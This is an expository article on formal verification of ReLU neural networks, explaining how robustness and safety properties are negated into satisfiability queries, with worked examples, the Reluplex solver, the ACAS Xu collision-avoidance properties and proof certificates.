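# Verifying neural networks by searching for violations: how robustness and safety properties are negated into satisfiability queries

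## From a claim about all inputs to a search for one violation

Neural network verification is a branch of formal methods that tries to prove mathematical statements about what a trained network does on a whole set of inputs, for instance that no small change to a given image alters the predicted label. Developers usually judge a network by running it on many test cases, which leaves most possible inputs unexamined. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020) note in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* that a network with good results on a large sample may still fail in new situations or under deliberate attack. A verifier is a program that tries to prove or disprove such a statement for the whole set at once. Most exact verifiers search for one input that breaks the statement, and if they establish that none exists, they have proved it.

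### What a ReLU network computes

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another through a series of layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before, adds a constant to each sum and applies a simple nonlinear function, called the activation function. Much of the verification literature focuses on the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes max(0, z), so it replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The last layer usually omits the activation function, so outputs can be negative.

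*An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) contains a very small ReLU network. One input feeds two hidden neurons (units between input and output) with weights 1 and −1, and the output is the first neuron's value plus twice the second's. An input of 3 produces hidden values 3 and 0, so the output is 3. An input of −3 produces 0 and 3, so the output is 6. A plot of output against input shows two straight lines that meet at zero. Larger ReLU networks have many more linear pieces. They divide the input space into flat-sided cells, and within each cell the network is a linear function. Exact verification relies on this because once we fix, for every ReLU, whether its input is positive or negative, only linear constraints remain, and standard algorithms solve those efficiently.

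A classifier has one output per class. These outputs are its scores (also known as logits), and the predicted class is the one with the highest score. The running example is a classifier with a single input x, two hidden neurons and three classes, A, B and C:

- h1 = max(0, x) and h2 = max(0, −x)
- A = 1 + h1
- B = 3·h1 − 0.5
- C = h1 + h2 − 0.25

At x = 0 the scores are 1, −0.5 and −0.25, so the network predicts class A, which we assume is correct.

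| x | A | B | C | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.75 | A |
| −0.6 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.35 | A |
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.25 | A |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.35 | A |
| 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 0.55 | B |
| 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.75 | B |

### Regions, properties and verdicts

An input region is the set of inputs that the guarantee must cover. In the running example it is |x| ≤ ε, which means every number within a distance ε of 0. A property is the statement to prove, namely that every input in the region gives an acceptable output. The most often studied property is robustness, which requires the correct class to keep the highest score throughout the region. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) illustrates it with a network that tells cats from dogs. If the network correctly labels an image as a cat, the output for "cat" must stay above the output for "dog" on every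 image made by changing each pixel by up to 0.1.

It helps to work with margins. A margin is the correct class's score minus a competitor's score, and the network is robust if every margin stays positive. Here the two margins are

- A − B = 1.5 − 2·h1
- A − C = 1.25 − h2

With ε = 0.6, neither hidden value can exceed 0.6. The margin over B is therefore at least 0.3 and the margin over C at least 0.65, so the network is robust on that region. With ε = 1, the network is not robust. A is the largest output everywhere between −1 and 0.75, but x = 0.8 gives A = 1.8 and B = 1.9. A property about all inputs in a region is false if it fails for even one of them, and that input is called a violation, or counterexample.

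A verifier sends its solver a query to find out whether any input meets all the listed constraints. The answer is SAT (satisfiable) if such an input exists and UNSAT (unsatisfiable) if none does. When the constraints describe a violation of a property, SAT refutes the property and UNSAT proves it. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it answers every query in its class with SAT or UNSAT. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, distinguish complete verifiers from weaker programs that can only refute some false properties, as an attack algorithm does when it finds a bad input, or only prove some true ones.

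The running example shows how a method can be incomplete. Suppose a program computes a range for each score separately on |x| ≤ 0.6. It finds that A lies between 1 and 1.6 and that B lies between −0.5 and 1.3. The ranges overlap, so the program cannot rule out B exceeding A, and it returns "unknown" even though the property holds. Computing the ranges separately ignores the fact that A and B rise together, since both depend on h1. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes how current tools deal with this. They start with bounds that take little compute. Where these are too loose, the complete method splits the problem into cases and computes new bounds for each, until it reaches a verdict or runs out of time.

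### Keeping the region and negating the output

Let X be the input region, f the network, and S the safe set, which contains the acceptable outputs. It takes four lines to turn a claim about all inputs into a search for one that violates it.

1. The property is: for every x, if x is in X, then f(x) is in S.
2. A statement about every x is false exactly when it is false for at least one x. So the negation is: for some x, the sentence "if x is in X, then f(x) is in S" is false.
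3. An "if … then" sentence is false in one situation only, when the "if" part is true and the "then" part is false.
4. The negation is therefore: some x in X has f(x) outside S.

The negation of the safety claim, ¬(∀x: x ∈ X ⇒ f(x) ∈ S), is equivalent to ∃x: x ∈ X ∧ f(x) ∉ S. Exactly one of the claim and its negation is true, so if a solver shows that no x in X has f(x) outside the safe set S, the claim holds for every x in X. In logical terms, a formula is valid, meaning true under every assignment of values, if and only if its negation is unsatisfiable.

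Only the output condition changes sides. The region stays as it was, and so do the equations of the network, because a violation has to be a real input with the output that the network really computes for it. For the running example the complete query is: find numbers x, h1, h2, A, B and C such that

- −ε ≤ x ≤ ε (the region, kept)
- h1, h2, A, B and C obey the network's equations (kept)
- A does not have the highest score (the output condition, negated)

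The query should negate only the output condition and leave the input region unchanged. Negating the region as well can produce errors in both directions. Take ε = 0.6, where the property holds. With both halves negated, the query looks for an x with |x| > 0.6 at which A loses. Since x = 0.8 qualifies, the solver returns SAT and a sound network appears faulty. The opposite error is more dangerous because the user receives a proof of a false statement. This can happen when a property places no limit on the inputs, as in the textbook's example, which requires two networks to agree on every possible image. In the running example, the corresponding claim is that A wins for every real number x, which is false because A loses at x = 0.8. But negating "any x whatever" gives "no x", and a query with no admissible inputs is UNSAT whatever the network computes.

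An empty input region also makes a proof meaningless, even when the negation is correct. If someone reverses the bounds and writes 0.6 ≤ x ≤ −0.6, no input satisfies them, so the solver correctly returns UNSAT and the property counts as proved, although the query never tested the network's behaviour.

Notation adds to the risk, because papers use the same letter for opposite things. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) use P for the input condition and Q for the condition the outputs should meet, so a counterexample satisfies P and not Q. Elboher and colleagues use Q for the negated property, so a counterexample satisfies P and Q. *Learning to Split* (2025) also uses its output condition for undesirable behaviour. In its toy case, the inputs range over [−1, 1] × [0, 1] and an output of −0.5 or less is undesirable. The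 point (0.3, 0.7) produces such an output, so the query is SAT. Someone who copies a condition from one paper into a tool that follows the other convention will search for inputs that satisfy the property instead of inputs that violate it.

### De Morgan's laws, polytopes and disjunctive normal form

"A does not have the highest score" is still a sentence with a "not" in front of it, and solvers generally want plain inequalities. De Morgan's laws remove the "not". They are two rules for moving a negation inside a compound statement:

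- not (P and Q) is the same as (not P) or (not Q)
- not (P or Q) is the same as (not P) and (not Q)

Robustness in the running example requires A > B and A > C. By the upper rule, its negation is B ≥ A or C ≥ A, so a tie counts as a violation. The lower rule applies to a weaker requirement, that A must not come last, which means A > B or A > C. Its negation is B ≥ A and C ≥ A. B reaches A when h1 is at least 0.75, and C reaches A when h2 is at least 1.25, but one of the two hidden values is always zero, so these cannot happen together. The weaker requirement therefore holds for every real x, even though robustness fails when h1 reaches 0.75.

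Geometrically, the three scores are a point (A, B, C) in space. A half-space is the set of points that satisfy one linear inequality, such as B ≥ A, whose boundary is the plane A = B. Liu and colleagues use "polytope" to mean the intersection of several half-spaces, which is the set of points where several linear inequalities all hold. The region |x| ≤ 0.6 is a one-dimensional polytope, defined by x ≤ 0.6 and −x ≤ 0.6. The set where A comes last is also a polytope, the wedge where B ≥ A and C ≥ A.

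The unsafe set for robustness, B ≥ A or C ≥ A, is not a polytope, because polytopes are convex and this set is not. In a convex set, the straight line between any two points stays inside the set. The scores (0, 1, −3) are unsafe because B scores highest, and (0, −3, 1) are unsafe because C does, but halfway between them lies (0, −1, −1), where A scores highest. Negation has therefore turned a convex safe set into a non-convex union of two half-spaces. This matters in practice because, according to Liu and colleagues, optimisation-based verifiers usually take the unsafe set as a constraint and need it to be convex.

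The remedy is to sort the formula into alternatives that are each convex. A formula is in disjunctive normal form when it is an "or" of "ands" of simple inequalities, and each of the alternatives joined by "or" is a disjunct. *Automatic Modular Abstractions for Linear Constraints* (2008) gives the rule that gets any formula over linear inequalities into this shape, repeated use of distributivity: "a and (b or c)" becomes "(a and b) or (a and c)". In the running example,

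- |x| ≤ ε and (B ≥ A or C ≥ A)

becomes

- (|x| ≤ ε and B ≥ A) or (|x| ≤ ε and C ≥ A)

Both disjuncts now include the region, and each restricts the scores to a single half-space. But the number of disjuncts can grow quickly. "(a or b) and (c or d)" expands into four disjuncts, and ten such pairs joined by "and" expand into 1,024.

*Vehicle* (2022) presents a language for writing properties of networks and a compiler that automatically translates them into solver queries. The solvers it targets accept only questions of the form "does an input exist such that all of these equalities and inequalities hold?", so the compiler leaves a "there exists" property alone and negates a "for all" property. It then rewrites the result in disjunctive normal form and turns each disjunct into a separate query, which for robustness can mean one query per wrong class. A property that mixes the two quantifiers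 produces an error message. Negating it would not help, because the negation of "for every x there is a y" is "there is an x such that for every y", which still contains a "for every" that the solver cannot accept.

People who write queries by hand have to negate the property themselves. Cordeiro and colleagues list this among the weaknesses of VNN-LIB, the common file format for such queries. The formal grammar for the new version, set out in *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), has "and", "or" and six kinds of comparison, but no "not". Before writing the file, a writer must therefore carry every negation down to the individual inequalities, where it turns A > B into A ≤ B.

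Each ReLU still adds an "or" to the problem after the output condition is sorted, because there are two alternatives: its input is positive and passes through, or it is negative and the result is zero. According to the textbook, most of the alternatives in a query come from ReLUs, and without alternatives the problem would be solvable in polynomial time. With them it is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case.

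### Checking a SAT answer and trusting an UNSAT answer

A SAT answer comes with an input that anyone can check by running the network on it once. For ε = 1, the solver might return x = 0.8. This lies within the region, and the network's scores there are 1.8, 1.9 and 0.55, so B wins. The check is valid however the solver found 0.8, even if its code has bugs. *DNNV* (Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, 2021) presents a framework that runs 13 verifiers from one input format. Whenever a verifier reports a violation, the framework runs the network on the returned input to confirm that the property fails.

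Running the original network on a reported violation is also useful when the solver works on a simplified network. *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (Cohen, Elboher and colleagues, 2022) uses a small network that computes 34·x for positive inputs, and looks for an input between 20 and 21 with an output above 800. No such input exists, since the output never exceeds 34 × 21 = 714. To make the search easier, the network's two hidden neurons can be merged into one so that the output may rise but never fall. The merged network computes 70·x, and the search finds a violation at x = 20, where the output is 1,400. Running the original network on 20 gives 680, which shows that the violation is not real. An UNSAT answer on the merged network would have held for the original too, because merging never lowers the output, but no single run of either network could have confirmed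 that answer.

For an UNSAT answer there is nothing to run. The solver asserts that something does not exist, and every input one tries and finds harmless is compatible both with a correct answer and with a solver that overlooked the violation. Bunel and colleagues stress that the task is to prove that no counterexample can exist, which is more than failing to find one. What is needed is an argument that covers the whole region. For the running example with ε = 0.6 it has four cases, one for each way of beating A and each sign of x:

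| Way to beat A | Case | What a violation would need | Why it is impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| B ≥ A | x ≥ 0, so h1 = x | 1.5 − 2x ≤ 0, so x ≥ 0.75 | the region has x ≤ 0.6 |
| B ≥ A | x ≤ 0, so h1 = 0 | 1.5 ≤ 0 | false as it stands |
| C ≥ A | x ≥ 0, so h2 = 0 | 1.25 ≤ 0 | false as it stands |
| C ≥ A | x ≤ 0, so h2 = −x | 1.25 + x ≤ 0, so x ≤ −1.25 | the region has x ≥ −0.6 |

This is a small example of the proof certificates used in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025). The verifier runs a linear programming solver on the linear part of the query. If that part has no solution, the query is UNSAT. If the solver finds a solution that also satisfies the ReLUs, the query is SAT. Otherwise the verifier picks a ReLU, splits the query into the case where it is active (its input is non-negative) and the case where it is inactive, and repeats.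 The splits form a tree, and an UNSAT verdict requires a contradiction at every leaf. Farkas's lemma, a result in linear algebra, guarantees that whenever linear constraints have no common solution, some weighted combination of them is plainly false. That combination is a short witness to the contradiction. In the top row of the table, doubling x ≤ 0.6 gives 2x ≤ 1.2, the violation needs 2x ≥ 1.5, and together they yield 1.5 ≤ 1.2. A separate and much simpler program can check the tree by confirming that the splits cover every case and redoing the arithmetic at each leaf.

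Good bounds shorten such proofs. In the running example, |x| ≤ 0.6 forces both h1 and h2 to be at most 0.6, which makes both margins positive without splitting into cases. Similarly, the toy proof of Isac and colleagues shrinks to a single node with two auxiliary bounds and no splits. On real networks, the proof trees can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, and the certificates become so large that they strain memory and slow the checker. By discarding facts that the final argument never uses, Isac and colleagues cut average proof size by 37% to 82%, depending on the benchmark, and checking time by 30% to 88%, but the verifier took 7% to 20% longer to run. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) point out in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* that verifiers also have to switch off some of their optimisations whenever they produce proofs,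 because the proof systems do not cover them.

Few verifiers produce certificates, so in most cases trusting an UNSAT answer means trusting the program that gave it. One way to test the program is to give it queries whose answers are already known. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester proposed a set of such queries for the field's annual contest, and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes how they work. Each query starts from a random logical formula over true/false variables whose satisfiability is known. The formula is converted into a ReLU network with one hidden layer and two outputs. When the inputs are all zeros and ones, the first output reaches 1 exactly when they satisfy the formula. The second output rises above zero if any input lies strictly between 0 and 1, which lets the query exclude such inputs. A verifier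 that answers UNSAT for a satisfiable formula has a bug. A verifier that passes the test may still have faults that show only on other kinds of network, but passing is evidence for its UNSAT answers that a user can gather without a certificate.

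## First encodings and the aircraft collision-avoidance properties, 2010 to 2017

### Keeping a robot arm within bounds

Some of the first solver queries about neural networks concerned a single output with two limits. In *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (2010), Pulina and Tacchella called a network safe if its output stays between a lower limit l and an upper limit h for every admissible input. A violation is an admissible input whose output is below l or above h. Their test network predicts the position of an industrial robot arm's tip along one axis from the arm's six joint angles. In all 141 training examples the tip was within 0.35 metres of the centre of the workspace, so they counted any prediction outside that range as unsafe.

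The hidden neurons used the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−r)), which is a smooth S-shaped curve. Linear constraints cannot represent this curve exactly, so Pulina and Tacchella covered it with boxes of width p. Within a box, a neuron may output any value between the bottom and the top, a range that always includes the true value. Their solver, HySAT, accepts any combination of "and" and "or", so one query can check for outputs both above and below the safe range. As with the merged network of Cohen and colleagues, an UNSAT answer carries over to the real network, but a SAT answer may be a false alarm. The solver returns a small interval for each joint angle, and the program runs the real network on the midpoints. If that output is within the limits, the program narrows the boxes and repeats the query.

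The network had three hidden neurons and a typical error of 2.4 centimetres, normally considered very satisfactory. The search still found inputs that pushed the prediction beyond 0.35 and even 0.55 metres. The tightest range it could prove was ±0.575 metres. Pulina and Tacchella then added the solver's false alarms to the training data and retrained the network, which reduced the proved range to ±0.45 metres. HySAT took much longer with narrower boxes. For a range of ±0.65 metres, it needed 0.13 seconds with p = 0.5, about 30 seconds with p = 0.05 and almost 27 hours with p = 0.005.

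### Looking for the nearest changed label

Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, studied how much a classifier's input has to change before its label does. They measured the change by the largest difference in any single pixel. Their encoding expresses "the network predicts label L" as an "and" of conditions, which require the score of L to be at least as high as each other score. "The label changes" is an "or" over the wrong labels. They expressed this "or" as a minimum, so the answer is the smallest of the distances to the nearest input with each wrong label.

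Solving this exactly was impractical because every ReLU adds another "or". Bastani and colleagues therefore fixed each ReLU in the state it has at the original input. This leaves a linear program but confines the search to the linear region around that input. To save time, they also tried only the label with the second-highest score. Both shortcuts can only remove possible violations from the search, so the computed distance can be too large but not too small. Failing to find a violation therefore doesn't prove that there are none.

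The running example shows what the shortcut of checking only the second-highest label can miss. At x = 0.1, the scores of A, B and C are 1.1, −0.2 and −0.15, so the program would look only for a point where C's score reaches A's. It would find none in the cell x ≥ 0, because C's score is always 1.25 below A's there. But B's score, which is the lowest at x = 0.1, reaches A's at x = 0.75 in the same cell.

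Even with these shortcuts, the linear programs found far more violations than an earlier attack. Bastani and colleagues tested LeNet, a small network that reads handwritten digits, and allowed each pixel to change by up to 20 of 255 brightness levels. The linear programs found a violation, meaning a changed label, for 7.15% of test images, against 1.32% for the earlier attack. Bastani and colleagues then retrained LeNet for two rounds on the examples found by that attack. The attack then succeeded on only 0.99% of images, but the linear programs still found violations for 6.97%. Retraining had mostly made the network resistant to one particular search, which is a good reason to want a complete verifier.

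### How Reluplex searches

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) presented a solver that covers every cell of the input region. They reported that earlier dedicated tools had handled only networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons, and that a 2012 follow-up by Pulina and Tacchella had also handled no more than 20. They also pointed out that in the method of Bastani and colleagues, it is unclear which cell to search when a ReLU's input is exactly zero. This happens in the running example at the original input, x = 0.

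Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving linear constraints. Simplex keeps a current value for every variable. When a value is outside its bounds, the algorithm changes it, adjusts the variables that depend on it, and repeats this until all values satisfy the constraints or it can show that no values will. Reluplex represents each ReLU by two variables, one for its input and one for its output. It allows the output value to differ from the ReLU of the input value at first, and corrects any mismatch later.

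Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network. Its two hidden neurons receive x and −x, and its output is the sum of the two hidden values. The query asks for an x between 0 and 1 with an output between 0.5 and 1. The search goes as follows:

1. Every variable starts at 0. The output is too low, so the solver raises it to 0.5.
2. The hidden values must add up to the output, so the solver raises the first hidden value to 0.5.
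3. The first ReLU now has input 0 and output 0.5, which is wrong. The solver raises its input to 0.5.
4. That input equals x, so x becomes 0.5 as well.
5. The second ReLU receives −0.5 and outputs 0, which is correct. All constraints hold and the answer is SAT.

The solver never had to split the problem into cases. A simpler program would try both states of every ReLU, which could take 2^300 cases for a network with 300 ReLUs. Reluplex splits on a ReLU only after repairing it five times. Katz and colleagues often found in their experiments that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs determined the states of the rest.

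The rules of Reluplex work on a conjunction, a list of linear constraints and ReLU relations that must all hold at once. The negations of several properties tested with Reluplex contain an "or", so they do not have this form.

### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It receives data about its own aircraft (the "ownship") and a nearby one (the "intruder") and gives one of five pieces of advice, called advisories:

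- clear-of-conflict (COC), which means that no turn is necessary
- weak left (WL) and weak right (WR), a turn of 1.5 degrees per second
- strong left (SL) and strong right (SR), a turn of 3 degrees per second

Developers had originally stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns that it was too large for certified aircraft hardware. Neural networks can replace the table using less than 3 megabytes. The prototype that Katz and colleagues studied had 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has five inputs (the distance between the aircraft, two angles and two speeds), six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total, and five outputs, one score per advisory.

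These networks choose the advice with the lowest score, whereas most classifiers choose the class with the highest, so it is easy to make a mistake when writing a query. The property "COC is not the maximal score" means that COC is never the worst advice, but someone who assumes that the network chooses the highest score would read it as a ban on advising COC.

Engineers had earlier tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, which Katz and colleagues considered insufficient for the networks.

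### Ten properties and what would violate them

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks and searched for a violation of each. An appendix to their paper gives each property's exact input limits and required output, and the negations below follow from those definitions. "Minimal" here means that no other score is lower.

| Property | Situation and requirement | Outputs that violate it | Shape of the unsafe set |
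|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant and much slower intruder: COC score is at most 1500 | COC > 1500 | one half-space |
| 2 | Same situation: COC is not maximal | COC ≥ each of the other four | one polytope, four inequalities |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching: COC is not minimal | COC ≤ each of the other four | one polytope, four inequalities |
| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, moving away but slower: COC is not minimal | COC ≤ each of the other four | one polytope, four inequalities |
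| 5 | Near intruder approaching from the left: SR is minimal | COC < SR, or WL < SR, or WR < SR, or SL < SR | four half-spaces |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away: COC is minimal | at least one other score < COC | four half-spaces |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: neither SR nor SL is minimal | SR ≤ all others, or SL ≤ all others | two polytopes, four inequalities each |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory WL: COC or WL is minimal | some score < COC, and some score < WL | sixteen pairs of inequalities |
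| 9 | Nearby intruder, previous advisory WR: SL is minimal | at least one other score < SL | four half-spaces |
| 10 | Far-away intruder: COC is minimal | at least one other score < COC | four half-spaces |

Take property 3. The input region has the intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and within 0.06 radians of straight ahead, with both aircraft flying fast towards each other. "COC is not minimal" means that at least one other score is lower than COC:

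- WL < COC or WR < COC or SL < COC or SR < COC

De Morgan's laws turn the "or" into an "and" and reverse each inequality:

- COC ≤ WL and COC ≤ WR and COC ≤ SL and COC ≤ SR

Reluplex can take these four inequalities together with the region and the network in a single query.

Property 5, by contrast, requires the network to advise a strong right turn (SR) when the intruder is 250 to 400 feet away on the left. "SR is minimal" is an "and" of four comparisons, so its negation is an "or" of four. One score below SR's is enough for a violation. A solver that accepts only conjunctions needs four queries, one for each comparison. A SAT answer to any of them refutes the property, and proving it requires UNSAT from all four.

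The form of the safe condition therefore determines whether the query splits. If the property forbids one advisory, the unsafe set is a single polytope, but if it requires one advisory, the unsafe set is a union of four half-spaces. Property 7 forbids two advisories and yields two polytopes. Property 8 allows either of two advisories, so a violation occurs only when other advisories beat both. Each of the two can be beaten by any of four others, which gives sixteen combinations that simplification can reduce to three.

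The input region can also contain an "or". In property 6, the intruder may be anywhere except roughly straight ahead. In the appendix, this is two ranges of the angle, from 0.7 to π and from −π to −0.7. Pairing each range with each of the four ways of beating COC gives eight conjunctions.

A property should be negated before it is split into separate checks. Checking property 3's four alternatives one at a time, first "WL is below COC throughout the region", then "WR is below COC throughout the region", and so on, can fail even when the property holds. This happens if, for example, WL is below COC in one half of the region and SL is below it in the other half, but no single advisory is below COC everywhere. The negated query avoids this problem because it is satisfied only by an input where none of the four scores is lower than COC.

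The version of simplex that Katz and colleagues describe uses only ≤, ≥ and =, so a strict inequality such as "WL < SR" would become "WL ≤ SR", which adds ties to the unsafe set. An UNSAT answer still proves the property, because it rules out ties as well as violations, but a SAT answer might reflect only a tie.

### How the alternatives reached the solver

Katz and colleagues report one result and one total time for each property, but do not explain how they ran properties with several alternatives. They mention that the standard techniques of SMT solvers (programs that combine logical search with arithmetic) can extend Reluplex from conjunctions to arbitrary formulas. Running each alternative separately would also have worked, and the table of results is consistent with either approach.

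The documentation of two later tools describes this step. *Functional properties of ACAS-Xu*, a tutorial for CAISAR, a platform that passes one specification to several verifiers, uses properties 1 and 3 as examples. It explains that Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, does not accept disjunctive formulas, so CAISAR splits such a goal into conjunctive parts, runs Marabou on each and combines the answers. *Verifying a specification* explains that the Vehicle compiler splits properties for the same reason.

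The CAISAR tutorial also shows that the numbers in a query can differ from those in the property it expresses, because the networks use rescaled values. The limit of 1500 in property 1 becomes about 3.99, and a distance of at least 55,947.691 feet becomes an input between 0.6 and about 0.68. Someone who negated the property correctly but typed 1500 would test a far weaker requirement.

### What the searches found

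| Property | Networks tested | Result | Total time in hours | Case splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | proved on 41, timed out on 4 | 109.6 for the 41 proofs | 1,522,384 |
| 2 | 36 | proved on 1, violated on 35 | 0.1 and 22.9 | 88,388 and 284,515 |
| 3 | 42 | proved on all | 7.8 | 52,080 |
| 4 | 42 | proved on all | 3.5 | 23,940 |
| 5 | 1 | proved | 5.4 | 58,914 |
| 6 | 1 | proved | 50.1 | 548,496 |
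| 7 | 1 | timed out | – | – |
| 8 | 1 | violated | 11.1 | 116,697 |
| 9 | 1 | proved | 27.7 | 227,002 |
| 10 | 1 | proved | 5.5 | 88,520 |

The 35 violations of property 2 did not lead to any repair. The networks strongly tend to repeat the previous advisory, so if the aircraft was already turning, COC could score worst even with a distant intruder. Katz and colleagues report that this was later judged acceptable. The SAT answers were correct, but the property was stricter than the designers needed.

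The violation of property 8 was a real defect. The solver found an input on which the network was inconsistent with the lookup table it was meant to replace. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

Properties 3 and 4, with one polytope each, took on average about 11 and 5 minutes per network. Properties 5, 6, 9 and 10, which split into four or more alternatives, took between 5 and 50 hours for a single network. The input regions also differ a great deal, so the difference in time cannot all be attributed to the splitting. Property 1 has the simplest output condition but places no limit on the two angles, and its 41 proofs took about 2.7 hours each. Property 7 has only two alternatives, but its region includes every angle and nearly the full range of distances and speeds, and the solver did not finish.

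The searches stayed far from the theoretical worst case of splitting on all 300 ReLUs in a network. The greatest reported depth of nested splits was 69, on property 8. For properties tested on several networks, Katz and colleagues give the average of the maximum depths. These ten properties have since become standard benchmarks for neural network verifiers.

### Comparison with general-purpose solvers

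To see whether a dedicated solver was necessary, Katz and colleagues also wrote eight much simpler queries. They used each one to check whether one output of an ACAS Xu network could reach a given constant, and in each case it could. They ran the queries on two of the networks with a four-hour limit.

| Solver | Queries solved | Time per solved query |
|---|---|---|
| CVC4 | 0 of 8 | – |
| Z3 | 0 of 8 | – |
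| Yices | 2 of 8 | 1 and 37 seconds |
| MathSat | 2 of 8 | 2,040 and 9,780 seconds |
| Gurobi | 3 of 8 | 1 second each |
| Reluplex | 8 of 8 | 2 to 93 seconds |

The first four are SMT solvers, and they received each ReLU as an "if … then … else" expression. Gurobi is an optimisation program, and its encoding gave each ReLU two on/off variables, one for the active state and one for the inactive state, and used a very large constant to cancel whichever equations did not apply. Gurobi was quick when it could avoid splitting into cases and timed out otherwise.

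All eight queries were satisfiable, so the comparison measures how quickly the solvers find an input and gives little evidence of how quickly they prove that none exists. The comparison is also uneven because the SMT solvers calculated with exact fractions, while Reluplex used ordinary floating-point numbers, which are faster but introduce small rounding errors. Reluplex checked the accumulated error after every 5,000 simplex steps and restored its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee correct answers.

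### Robustness of the advisories

They also tested one of the networks for robustness at five input points, checking whether the advisory at each point stays the same when no input changes by more than δ. The original advisory must keep the lowest score, so the negation has four alternatives, as in property 5. Times are in seconds.

| Point | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.075 | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.025 | δ = 0.01 |
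|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SAT, 135 | SAT, 239 | SAT, 24 | UNSAT, 609 | UNSAT, 57 |
| 2 | UNSAT, 5,880 | UNSAT, 1,167 | UNSAT, 285 | UNSAT, 57 | UNSAT, 5 |
| 3 | UNSAT, 863 | UNSAT, 436 | UNSAT, 99 | UNSAT, 53 | UNSAT, 1 |
| 4 | SAT, 2 | SAT, 977 | SAT, 1,168 | UNSAT, 656 | UNSAT, 7 |
| 5 | UNSAT, 14,560 | UNSAT, 4,344 | UNSAT, 1,331 | UNSAT, 221 | UNSAT, 6 |

The results in each row narrow down how much change the network tolerates at that point. At point 4, the network is robust at 0.025 but not at 0.05, and further queries between these values would give a closer estimate. The network is robust at points 2, 3 and 5 for every tested value. Proofs take much longer for larger regions. At point 5, the time rises from 6 seconds to about four hours.

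These tests cover only the neighbourhoods of five points. Katz and colleagues also describe a global version, which runs two copies of the network on inputs that differ by at most δ and requires the copies' scores for each output to differ by at most ε. The negation has two alternatives for each output, because the first copy's score can be more than ε above or below the second's. The global query has twice as many ReLUs and its inputs can be anywhere, and Katz and colleagues could prove the property only for small networks.

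### Why one conjunction is already hard

Splitting a property into conjunctions produces queries that the solver accepts, but each query can still be very hard to solve. Katz and colleagues prove that deciding whether a ReLU network can satisfy a single conjunction of linear constraints on its inputs and outputs is NP-complete.

The proof translates a well-known hard problem, 3-SAT, into such a query. A 3-SAT formula has true/false variables and a list of clauses. Each clause is an "or" of three items, and each item is a variable or its negation. The question is whether some choice of values makes every clause true. The network that represents the formula works like this:

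1. It has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false.
2. For a negated variable it computes 1 − x.
3. For a clause with items q1, q2 and q3 it computes 1 − max(0, 1 − (q1 + q2 + q3)). This is 0 if all three are false and 1 if at least one is true.
4. The output adds up the clause values. With n clauses, it reaches n only if every clause is true.

The query is whether any input makes the output equal to n. A method that could always answer this quickly could also solve 3-SAT quickly.

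However, network inputs are real numbers, so they can take values other than 0 and 1. If every input is 0.5, every item is also 0.5, each clause adds up to 1.5, and the network treats all clauses as true, so every formula would appear satisfiable. Katz and colleagues tried to exclude such inputs by computing max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) for each variable x, with a very small ε, and requiring the result to be between 0 and ε. But every x from 0 to 1 meets this condition, including 0.5, which gives 0. Requiring the result to be at least ε/2 works, because it forces x to be within ε/2 of 0 or 1. The clause values are then only approximately 0 or 1, so the query requires an output of at least n(1 − ε/2). If ε is below 2/(n + 3), a single false clause keeps the output under this limit.

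*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) repairs this step and fills another gap. NP-completeness also requires that a proposed solution be quick to check. Katz and colleagues argued that one can run the network on the proposed input, but they did not show that a suitable input can always be written with a reasonable number of digits. A follow-up, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), supplies the missing bound and notes that an extended version of the Reluplex paper had left the flaw uncorrected. Such a bound exists because fixing the state of every ReLU leaves a linear program, and if a linear program with rational coefficients has a solution, it has one of manageable length.

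The result holds, and the 2021 paper strengthens it by showing that the problem remains NP-hard even for networks with one layer and for simple specifications. In the 3-SAT construction, the output condition is a single polytope, and the network's ReLUs encode the "or" in each clause.

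## Robustness as one query or one query per wrong class, 2017 to 2019

For a classifier with more than two classes, the negation of robustness contains an "or". A verifier can give the whole "or" to the solver in one query or run a separate query for each wrong class. Both methods give the same verdict, but they differ in running time and in how much the user learns from the answer.

### Negating "the correct class scores highest"

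Suppose a classifier has K classes, s_j(x) is the score of class j on input x, and class c is correct throughout the input region X. "Class c has the highest score" is an "and" of K − 1 comparisons:

- s_c(x) > s_j(x) for every class j other than c

By De Morgan's laws, its negation is an "or" of K − 1 comparisons:

- s_j(x) ≥ s_c(x) for at least one class j other than c

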